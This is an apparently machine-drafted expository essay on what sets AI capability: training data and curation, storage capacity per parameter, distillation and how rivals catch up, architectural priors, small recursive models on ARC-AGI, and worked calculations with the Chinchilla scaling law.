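Another method is to have a language model rewrite web pages, for example by turning a rambling discussion into a clear explanation. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters trained on such text averaged 63.7 per cent on 14 tests, 2.6 percentage points higher than when trained on the best earlier synthetic dataset. Because both datasets were synthetic, the comparison shows that some ways of rewriting work better than others, but not how much rewriting helps overall.

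### A controlled comparison

To measure the effect of curation, Li and colleagues trained the same network on each of five web datasets. Each model had 3 billion parameters and was trained with the same settings on 200 billion tokens, which took about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. They tested the models on ten benchmarks. The table gives the scores on three of them and the average across all ten, in per cent.

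| Training data | Primary-school maths (GSM8K) | Broad exam (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.6 | 28.0 | 67.2 | 44.3 |
| Dolma3 | 3.8 | 40.6 | 66.9 | 45.3 |
| Nemotron-CC | 2.6 | 36.3 | 72.8 | 45.7 |
| DCLM | 3.7 | 39.2 | 71.6 | 46.3 |
| CuraWeb | 8.2 | 47.2 | 71.1 | 48.1 |

With compute and architecture fixed, changing the data raised the MMLU score from close to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing, to 47 per cent. Part of that gain may come from learning to handle multiple-choice questions, which small models often can't do, rather than from extra knowledge. The averages differ by less than four points, but all five datasets had already been heavily filtered, so the comparison probably understates the gain over raw web pages.

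CuraWeb led the runner-up, DCLM, by 1.8 points. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that repeating a training run with a different random starting point can shift scores on most tasks by as much as 2 points, so a 1.8-point lead on a single test would mean little. CuraWeb's lead is more convincing because it is an average over ten tests, and it held when Li and colleagues extended both runs to a trillion tokens.

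Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets. When they compared two datasets, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion parameters about 80 per cent of the time. Much of what makes a dataset good therefore carries over to larger models, at least across this range.

### Expert demonstrations and practice tasks

The web has plenty of finished contracts and proofs but few records of how people produced them. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor therefore pay lawyers, doctors, mathematicians and other specialists to do tasks and write down their reasoning, which AI developers use as training examples. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, stresses how specific this work is in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). One job advertisement sought people to turn old documents into polished Word files.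 He reckons that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

Experts also help build tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task comes with an environment for the model to act in, such as a copy of a shopping website, and a way to check the result. The model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. Patel regards this as a way of producing data, in which the developer uses compute to find good examples and the model learns from them. This only works if the model occasionally succeeds, so developers usually teach it from demonstrations first.

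Millidge put the revenue of Scale and Surge at around $1 billion each in 2025, most of it apparently from AI laboratories. The laboratories would hardly spend that much if web text and more chips were enough. Millidge thinks the need for so many examples suggests that today's systems lack some essential ability to learn, and he now expects human-level AI somewhat later. One reader of his post replied on LessWrong that companies could repeat the process skill by skill until they had automated most jobs. The reader added that models already improve at some things nobody trained them on, as Claude has at playing Pokémon. If such transfer grows, teaching each new skill will take fewer experts.

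### How much a network can store

A network can store only part of what its training data contain, however good the data are. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit by training networks on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They picked birth dates, universities and employers at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies held. Recording which of 300 universities someone attended, for instance, takes about 8.2 bits. Networks of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it came up 100 times. The architecture hardly mattered at 1,000 repetitions, but at 100 some designs stored about a quarter less than others. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge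 in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training networks on random strings. Their networks only had to reproduce the strings, while Allen-Zhu and Li's had to learn facts from many different wordings, which may explain some of the gap. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range. When Morris and colleagues used ordinary text, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace those details with general patterns.

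At 2 bits per parameter, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro could hold 3.2 trillion bits, about a tenth of a bit for each token it learned from. This calculation includes all its parameters, not just the active ones, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that a mixture of experts stores nearly as much as an ordinary network of the same total size. A model like this has to lose almost all the detail in its data, and what it keeps depends heavily on what the data repeat.

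Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing seven parts junk with one part useful text cut the useful knowledge a network stored by a factor of 20 when each fact came up 100 times. Starting every useful passage with a marker, much like a website's name, reduced the loss to a factor of two. The networks had evidently been wasting capacity on junk because they couldn't distinguish it from useful text.

Small networks gain the most from filtered data because they have little capacity to spare. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions. A network of 15 million parameters performed worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, however long it trained. Networks of 330 million parameters or more eventually performed better with the unfiltered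 sample than with any of the five. Even adding pages with their words in random order helped in the end, since a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough network can handle bad text in separate parts of itself, where it doesn't interfere with the rest.

Their strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, so the networks were trained on the same text many times. The experiment therefore partly shows the effect of running out of good text. Developers usually have far more text than they have the compute to train on. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their copy of Common Crawl would beat using a standard filter only at around 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Below that level, filtering saves compute. They also expect filtering to remain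 useful for removing text that is well written but false, which a larger network would learn.

### Why followers catch up

Patel's most original argument is that AI companies can catch up with rivals quickly because data are easy to copy. Epoch AI reported in May that, since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. A company can put questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. But it can't see the rival's training settings or small improvements in design. If those settings and improvements drove most of the progress, Patel argues, catching up would be harder than it has been.

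Distillation does work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. It estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

But methods spread too. DeepSeek publishes many of its own, researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and a rival's success shows what is worth trying. Several laboratories had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. A small academic team with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that open models took 8.5 months to match o1 and only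 5 to 6 months to match the first strong models for agent work. They think rivals work out each new advance and rebuild it, and that distillation speeds this up.

Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also doubts that distillation explains much, though he shares Patel's view of data. He argues that copied answers give a model a start, but that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which DeepSeek showed can work without any copied reasoning in an early version of R1. He thinks Western companies also distil, from human experts, and that Chinese companies copy models mainly because it is cheaper. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, likewise argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, and that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.

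Followers also have more compute than they used to. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released up to March 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute. However, they calculated compute from model size and the amount of training text (6ND), so training on more text counted as using more compute. They counted the effect of better data under other factors, including differences between companies, which were large for smaller models. Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did. Much of that difference may be due to its Phi models, which were trained on textbook-like text.

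Compute can't be the whole explanation either. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 less than six months later. Better data, copied answers and better methods could all have contributed.

The four-month figure may also understate how far followers lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble well-known tests. A general index may therefore show followers closer than they are. That fits Millidge's claim that models become good at whatever their data target. Followers catch up fast enough to show that whatever drives progress is easy to copy or rediscover, but this is true of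 methods as well as data.

### The same data at different sizes

The main objection to the data view is that models trained on the same data can differ widely in capability. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on answers from R1. According to Epoch AI, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while the 7-billion model scored 55.5 per cent and the 1.5-billion model scored 28.9 per cent.

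Betker's claim is consistent with this, because it applies only to models with enough parameters and training. On this view, more compute brings a model closer to a target set by its dataset. This is a fair reply, but it makes the claim much less important in practice. A model that can store a tenth of a bit per token is far from reproducing its dataset, so developers can still improve it by adding compute without changing the data.

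Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding doesn't depend on unlimited size. It supports the narrower claim, which Lourie and colleagues also make, that models with equal loss on the same data have equal abilities. Compute and design determine how low the loss gets, and the data largely determine what a model can do at that loss.

Reinforcement learning complicates the view that data set the level, because the examples come from the model's own attempts. Two models that practise on the same tasks learn from different data, since the stronger one finds solutions that the weaker one never reaches. The developer can choose the tasks, but how much a model learns from them depends on what it could already do and how many attempts the developer has the compute to run.

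## The view that architecture and learning rule set the level

Betker's claim that the dataset determines the model depends on having plenty of examples. When examples are scarce, many hypotheses fit them equally well, and the learner's design determines which one it adopts. People who think architecture and learning rule matter most believe that much of what we call intelligence is learning from scarce examples, and that today's networks have the wrong design for it.

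### How a prior works

A row of ten lamps, each on or off, can show 2^10 = 1,024 patterns. If a hidden rule labels every pattern "yes" or "no", there are 2^1024 possible rules. Each labelled pattern the learner sees eliminates half of the rules that remain. After 1,000 different patterns, 2^24 rules still fit, and exactly half of them give "yes" for any pattern the learner hasn't seen, so a learner that treats all rules as equally likely can only guess.

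If the learner assumes that the label depends on a single lamp, only 20 rules remain, two for each lamp, and five well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right one. But if the true label is "yes" whenever most of the lamps are on, this learner will never find the rule, however many examples it gets.

A standard result in learning theory gives the number of random examples that is enough:

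m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of rules the learner considers, which must include the right one. After m examples, any rule that fits them all will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 per cent confidence that the error is at most 10 per cent, a learner considering 20 rules needs 60 examples. A learner considering every possible rule would need over 7,000, so the bound is no help in that case, because only 1,024 patterns exist.

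Neural networks have softer priors than this. A large network can represent almost any rule, but it learns some rules far more easily than others.

Convolution, which Yann LeCun and colleagues used to read handwritten digits in 1989, is the best-known example. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel. If a network's first layer detected 64 kinds of feature at every position, and every output had its own connection to every input, the layer would need about 480 billion parameters. A convolutional layer instead slides 64 filters, each three pixels by three, across the image and uses the same parameters at every position, so it needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 parameters.

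This design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere. If a cat moves to the right, the filters' responses move with it. Later layers pool responses from neighbouring positions, which makes the final answer fairly insensitive to where the cat is. A fully connected network would have to learn to recognise cats in the top left and cats in the bottom right separately.

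The same assumptions fit poorly elsewhere. Cannell points out in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* that sharing filters across space works less well in the later stages of vision and not at all for planning or language, where the brain doesn't repeat one operation over a map.

### What "no free lunch" implies

The lamps also illustrate the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, which for yes-or-no labels means getting 50 per cent right. A method therefore needs assumptions to learn, and any assumption that improves its results on some rules must worsen them on others.

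An architecture that does better on one task can fail completely on another. In a small experiment, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) compared puzzle-solving networks that differed only in how they combined information from different squares of a grid. One version used attention, and the other used a plain layer with a fixed connection between every pair of squares. The plain layer solved 87.4 per cent of hard Sudokus, compared with 74.7 per cent for attention, but it solved none of the large mazes, while attention solved 85.3 per cent of them.

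The theorem doesn't imply that general-purpose learning is impossible or that every field needs its own design, though people sometimes read it that way. It gives every rule equal weight, and almost all of the 2^1024 lamp rules are patternless lists that nobody would ever need to learn. The regularities of the real world are a tiny and unusually simple subset, so a learner that favours simple rules can do well across all of them and lose accuracy only on noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argued this in 2023 and showed that networks designed for images could also find regularities in unrelated tables of data.

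### The Vision Transformer

In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a model with most of the usual built-in assumptions about images removed. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into 196 square patches and treats them like words in a sentence. Attention can connect any two patches from the first layer on, and the network has to learn from data even which patches are neighbours.

Large Vision Transformers did worse than convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million images, about as well with 14 million, and better with 300 million. The best Vision Transformer scored 88.6 per cent on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition, against 87.5 per cent for the best comparable convolutional network, and took about a quarter of the compute to pretrain. Many researchers concluded that a strong prior helps when data are scarce but hinders learning when they are plentiful.

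Later work supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Touvron and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer on the 1.3 million images alone and raised its score from about 78 to 82 per cent, mostly by cropping, recolouring and blending the pictures during training. These alterations also act as a prior, since the network learns from them which changes to a picture leave its subject the same. This prior comes from the data instead of the architecture. In 2022, Liu and colleagues modernised an ordinary convolutional network, and it matched the transformers of the day. The following year, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and reached 90.4 per cent, roughly what Vision Transformers achieved with similar compute.

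The convolutional prior made up for a great deal of missing data when networks trained on a million images. It gave almost no benefit at a few billion, but it never became much of a handicap. The 2020 result had compared a new design with an old one that nobody had tuned as carefully. If this pattern is general, the prior mainly determines how much data a network needs to reach a given level, and it matters most where more data isn't available.

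### What today's systems might lack

Steven Byrnes, who replied to Cotra that nobody can run an undiscovered algorithm, makes the boldest case for a missing ingredient. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he supposes that people could understand the brain's learning algorithm and that it differs from all of deep learning, for example by searching for small programs that explain sensory input. If so, we can learn little about it from neural network scaling laws, and an AI that used it should need about as little data as a person does.

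Byrnes also estimates how soon transformative AI might follow the discovery of a new algorithm. Deep learning took seven years to get from AlexNet, the 2012 network that made it popular, to the billion-parameter GPT-2. Because much of today's hardware and expertise would carry over, he guesses that building the tools for a new algorithm would take three to six years. He gives at least a 25 per cent chance that transformative AI would arrive within ten years of the discovery, from training runs costing under $10 million. He says in that essay that he doesn't exactly believe its assumptions, but in his 2025 series "Foom & Doom" he argues in earnest that a simple core of intelligence remains undiscovered. His main evidence is that people need little data to learn, but there are other possible explanations for this, including information already stored in the genome.

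Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks AI systems may lack the right training objectives. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel at the end of 2025, he suggested that much of what evolution built into the brain is loss functions. A language model has one simple objective during pretraining, whereas the brain may have many, each for a different region and switching on at different ages, so that a baby attends to faces before speech and to speech before social standing. He had set out the idea with Wayne and Kording in 2016. One piece of evidence is that the older, deeper parts of the brain, which would generate these signals, contain a greater variety of cell types than the cortex, which does most of the learning. But those parts also regulate hunger, sleep and body temperature, and these functions alone could require the variety.

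Cannell accepts part of this. He says newborns have a crude face detector, little better than a smiley-face template, that helps the brain find the much better detector it later learns. But he uses such circuits to explain how people come to care about one another, and thinks most of their capability comes from prediction and curiosity.

LeCun also thinks the objective is wrong, but for a different reason. A model that must predict every pixel of a video uses most of its capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of leaves. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), summarizes the present and future scenes and predicts the future summary from the present one, so it can leave out whatever is unpredictable. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on over a million hours of video. After training on only 62 hours of robot recordings as well, it could plan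 simple grasping and placing movements in laboratories that were not in its training data. This result is promising for robots but a long way from general intelligence.

LeCun's best-known argument against language models has not held up well. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, the probability that it produces n tokens without going wrong is (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as the answer gets longer. The calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but the agents that AISI tested could.

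### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, objected to the field's practice of measuring progress by skill at particular tasks. He argued that such skill shows little about intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. A chess program can beat every human yet be unable to learn draughts. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its existing knowledge and new experience to gain skill at tasks it hasn't met.

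His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their correct outputs. The solver has to work out the rule, which differs in every puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely only on "core knowledge" that people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so having read more gives a solver no advantage.

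For five years, the results supported Chollet's view. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. Even the much larger GPT-4.5 reached only about 10 per cent, while people scored above 95 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*.

### Very small models on ARC-AGI

In 2025, networks thousands of times smaller than a language model began to beat leading models on these puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the Singapore company Sapient, has 27 million parameters and two modules, a slow "planner" and a fast "worker", loosely modelled on the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters.

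The Tiny Recursive Model starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer and a scratchpad of numbers. The network updates the scratchpad several times, then uses it to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle. Training compares the answer with the correct one, adjusts the parameters, and continues from the revised answer for up to 16 rounds. Because the network reuses the same few parameters at every step, it performs a long computation but has little capacity to memorise. When the model was trained on only 1,000 Sudokus, doubling its layers from two to four while keeping the computation about equal lowered its score from 87.4 to 79.5 per cent.

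The table gives the percentage of ARC-AGI puzzles solved within two attempts. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set from 2025.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Simpler Tiny Recursive Model (November 2026) | about 7 million | 50.0 | 8.3 |
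| Cognizant's grid transformer (September 2026) | 75 million | about 76 | about 17 |

The Tiny Recursive Model trained for about three days on four H100 chips, which comes to at most 10^21 FLOP. Pretraining the model behind DeepSeek-R1 took about 3,000 times as much.

The comparison favours the small models in several ways. They can do only the task they were trained for, and their scores are for public puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model dropped to 32 and 2 per cent on hidden puzzles. The hierarchical and recursive models also train on the worked examples from the puzzles they will be tested on, though not on the answers. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training data, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent, so most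 of its ability came from fitting each test puzzle directly.

Cognizant's model reads one of a puzzle's worked examples when it answers, but the hierarchical and recursive models don't. They get a label that identifies the puzzle and look up what they learned about it. When Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues replaced the labels with a blank one (*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, 2025), the Tiny Recursive Model's score fell from 40 per cent to zero. Each altered copy of each puzzle has its own label, stored as 512 numbers. For 960 puzzles with 1,000 copies of each, the labels take up about 490 million numbers, which aren't counted in the model's 7 million parameters.

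The brain-like hierarchy mattered little. ARC Prize replaced it with an ordinary transformer of the same size and lost only about 5 points. Repeated revision of the answer mattered much more, mainly during training. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that, once trained, the Tiny Recursive Model scored 38 per cent after its first round of revision and 40.5 per cent after its last. The altered copies also matter. By rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids, designers teach the network that a puzzle's rule stays the same under these changes, just as Touvron and colleagues did with photographs. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) credits its result partly to such copies and partly to a design that preserves the grid's two-dimensional layout.

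The clearest evidence that design matters comes from *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), in which Glass, Zhang and Swoboda merged the network's answer and scratchpad into one set of numbers. When each step overwrote these numbers, the network solved 99 per cent of its training Sudokus but only 55 per cent of new ones. When some of the numbers changed quickly and others slowly, and the network took its answer only from the slow ones, it solved 91 per cent of new ones. Both versions used the same data, compute and number of parameters.

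### Where ARC-AGI stands now

General models have since overtaken the specialists. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90 per cent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, as the commentator Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Systems that must run offline on limited hardware also caught up. Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry in the 2026 ARC Prize competition scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

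Chollet had meanwhile made the test harder. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. When Chollet (2026) introduced it in March, people could solve every game and the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard test software and 99.9 per cent with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage over machines in this kind of efficiency.

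This is a serious problem for the claim that today's approach can't produce efficient learners, since Chollet asked for efficiency on new tasks. He can fairly reply that enlarging pretrained models didn't achieve it. In his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he said that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalisation and that the big gains came with models that reason at length. But as far as outsiders can tell, nobody had to build core knowledge or a brain-like algorithm into the network to get those gains. A network can acquire a prior by training on many tasks and then apply it to the next one.

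Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure deep learning, reads the result differently. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he notes that Astra kept track of the games in a compact algebraic notation, and he takes this as vindication for those who wanted AI to use explicit symbols. But Astra devised the notation itself, so the result is better evidence that symbols are useful than that they need to be designed in. OpenAI has not explained how Astra works, so it is unclear how much its architecture changed.

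ARC Prize and Marcus both deny that the score proves general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. Astra also started them with far more prior experience than any person has, which counts against it under Chollet's definition. Its efficiency within a game doesn't show how efficiently it acquired that ability.

### Whether successful designs converge

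Cannell thinks arguments over architecture matter less than they seem to, because successful designs end up alike. Evolution and engineering are subject to the same physical limits, so both produce large networks with simple, general learning rules. As parallels, he cites normalisation, which keeps signals within a useful range and is a common circuit in the brain, and attention, which does much the same job as synapses that change quickly. Networks trained to predict images or words also develop internal features that closely match recordings from the corresponding parts of the brain.

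Some of these parallels are weaker evidence than they look, because engineers deliberately borrowed several ideas from neuroscience rather than reaching them independently. Cannell himself attributes the matching features to a shared task, predicting similar data. These features show that different designs can learn the same things, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found with transformers and Mamba, but not that the designs need equal amounts of data or compute to do so.

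Cannell also did not think that engineers had finished converging. In 2022 he said the existing transformer was unlikely to scale to human-level AI, because information passes through it only once, in a fixed number of steps. It can review its work only by reading the text it has written, which he considered a slow and narrow channel. Reasoning models have since achieved much more through that channel than he expected, and the recursive puzzle-solvers show what is possible with a wider one. He and Byrnes therefore disagree mostly about how large a change is still needed.

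Cannell also argues that a flexible brain can overcome its prior. He writes that visual areas that receive no visual input can become a sonar system. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale scanned two of them in 2011 and found that echoes activated their primary visual cortex but not that of two sighted people. In 2019, Norman and Thaler found that in expert blind echolocators this region maps the direction of sounds much as it normally maps the visual field.

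But the region would have formed a map of space anyway, so its inherited layout seems to have survived the change of input. Norman, Hartley and Thaler reported in 2024 that the visual cortex of sighted adults also responded to echoes after ten weeks of training. Ten weeks is probably too short for extensive rewiring, which suggests that the connections already existed. Makin and Krakauer argued in 2023 that in many famous cases of reorganisation, including those in blind people, the brain strengthens abilities a region already had.

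In ferrets, Mriganka Sur's group rerouted nerves from the eye to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use them to see. But the map of angles was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, and the animals' vision through this route was less sharp.

This is good evidence that one learning rule can handle several senses, which weakens the case for needing a separate design for each. It can't show that the learning rule is unimportant, because all these brains kept the same rule and received different data. Testing Byrnes's claim would require changing the rule and keeping the data the same. The closest thing to that test in nature is a comparison with birds. Ravens rival apes at some kinds of problem-solving without the six-layered cortex of mammals, so the layers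 can't be essential for those kinds. But birds and mammals inherited from a common ancestor much of the machinery that changes synapses, so ravens don't show what a brain with a different learning rule could do.

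## Why a bigger model stops helping when the data are fixed

Compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that developers quadruple their pretraining compute each year, while the text on the web grows by 3 per cent. If that continues, developers will have to put far more compute into roughly the same data. The obvious way is to train a larger network, and scaling laws predict fairly precisely how much that helps.

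### How Chinchilla corrected the first scaling laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token. They concluded that a developer should train a very large model on a modest amount of text and stop well before the loss levels off. They calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built larger models but kept training them on about 300 billion tokens. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on just over one token per parameter.

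Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with roughly Gopher's compute but a quarter of its parameters and more than four times its text. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, over 7 points better than Gopher. It also beat a model with 530 billion parameters on a wide range of tests.

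Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model reaches its best loss only at the end of that schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and took the losses for smaller amounts of text from partway through, which made short training runs look worse than they are. Later studies, reviewed in *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), also blamed how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, other researchers have reproduced the rule of equal growth and found that it still holds after sizeable changes to the underlying figures.

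### A worked example with one trillion tokens

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted treats loss as a floor plus two shortfalls, one from limited size and one from limited data. With their published constants, it is:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

With these constants, limited size added only 0.05 to Gopher's loss, while limited data added 0.25.

The constants themselves turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a figure in the paper, using the position of each dot to get the model's size and compute and its colour to get the loss. The published formula fitted these points badly. One reason was that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The other was that their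 fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The re-fit is:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The re-fit is more believable because it agrees with the paper's two other methods, which pointed to about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70.

If a developer has one trillion tokens and uses each once, the data term is fixed at about 0.18 with the original constants, and only the size term can shrink.

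| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Loss, re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 2.05 | 2.08 |
| 70 billion | 4.2 × 10^23 | 1.95 | 1.98 |
| 700 billion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.91 | 1.94 |
| 7 trillion | 4.2 × 10^25 | 1.89 | 1.92 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.87 | 1.90 |

Each tenfold increase in size removes a little over half of the remaining loss above the floor, so with the original constants the loss falls by 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.02. A loss of 2.05 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 12.8 per cent. With the same data, an infinitely large model would give it 15.4 per cent.

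The compute in the fourth row would reduce the loss further if the developer could find more text. Training a model with 700 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes the same 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the predicted loss is 1.82, or 1.89 with the re-fit. Either figure is lower than a model of any size could reach with one trillion tokens.

The lower rows of the table are extrapolations, since the largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained for the fit had about 16 billion parameters. These rows are probably optimistic too. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because some of them, for unknown reasons, had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other runs with similar compute. The model with 7 trillion parameters would have even fewer tokens per parameter, only 0.14.

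### How much data a larger model can replace

The formula also gives a general exchange rate between parameters and data. Start from the compute-optimal point, where a developer has divided a budget between size and data in the best way. Making the model 1 per cent larger and the dataset 1 per cent smaller leaves compute unchanged. It must also leave the loss almost unchanged, or the starting point would not have been the best one. The larger model cuts the size term by about α per cent of its value, and the smaller dataset raises the data term by about β per cent. For these to cancel:

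α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the model grow without limit and cut the data to some smaller amount D′ until the loss is back where it started. The size term has vanished, so the data term alone must equal the old total:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This comes to 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the re-fit. Even with infinitely many parameters, a developer would still need about an eighth or a seventh of the data. Conversely, unlimited data would reduce the number of parameters needed by a factor of about 10 with the original constants and 7 with the re-fit.

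The first reductions in data take little extra compute, but the compute needed for further reductions rises very steeply. These figures use the re-fit and compare each case with the compute-optimal model that has the same loss.

| Data used | Model size needed | Total compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| One quarter | 17 times | 4.3 times |
| One sixth | 450 times | 75 times |
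| One seventh | about 240,000 times | about 35,000 times |

A developer can therefore make up for a twofold or fourfold shortage of text by training a larger model with a manageable increase in compute, but not for a tenfold shortage, at least with a single pass over the data.

This happens because the formula adds the two shortfalls. Extra parameters shrink only the size term, so they barely help once that term is close to zero. Economists call such inputs complements, just as ovens and flour are complements in a bakery, where another oven is no use once the flour has run out. Cannell's P = CT multiplies its factors instead, so on its own it would let a large enough network make up for any shortage of data. A network with 7 trillion parameters and one billion tokens has the same P as one with 7 billion parameters and one trillion tokens, but Chinchilla's formula gives the first a loss of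 2.95 and the second 2.05. P = CT therefore depends heavily on Cannell's condition that a network's capacity should roughly match its data, which rules out such lopsided cases.

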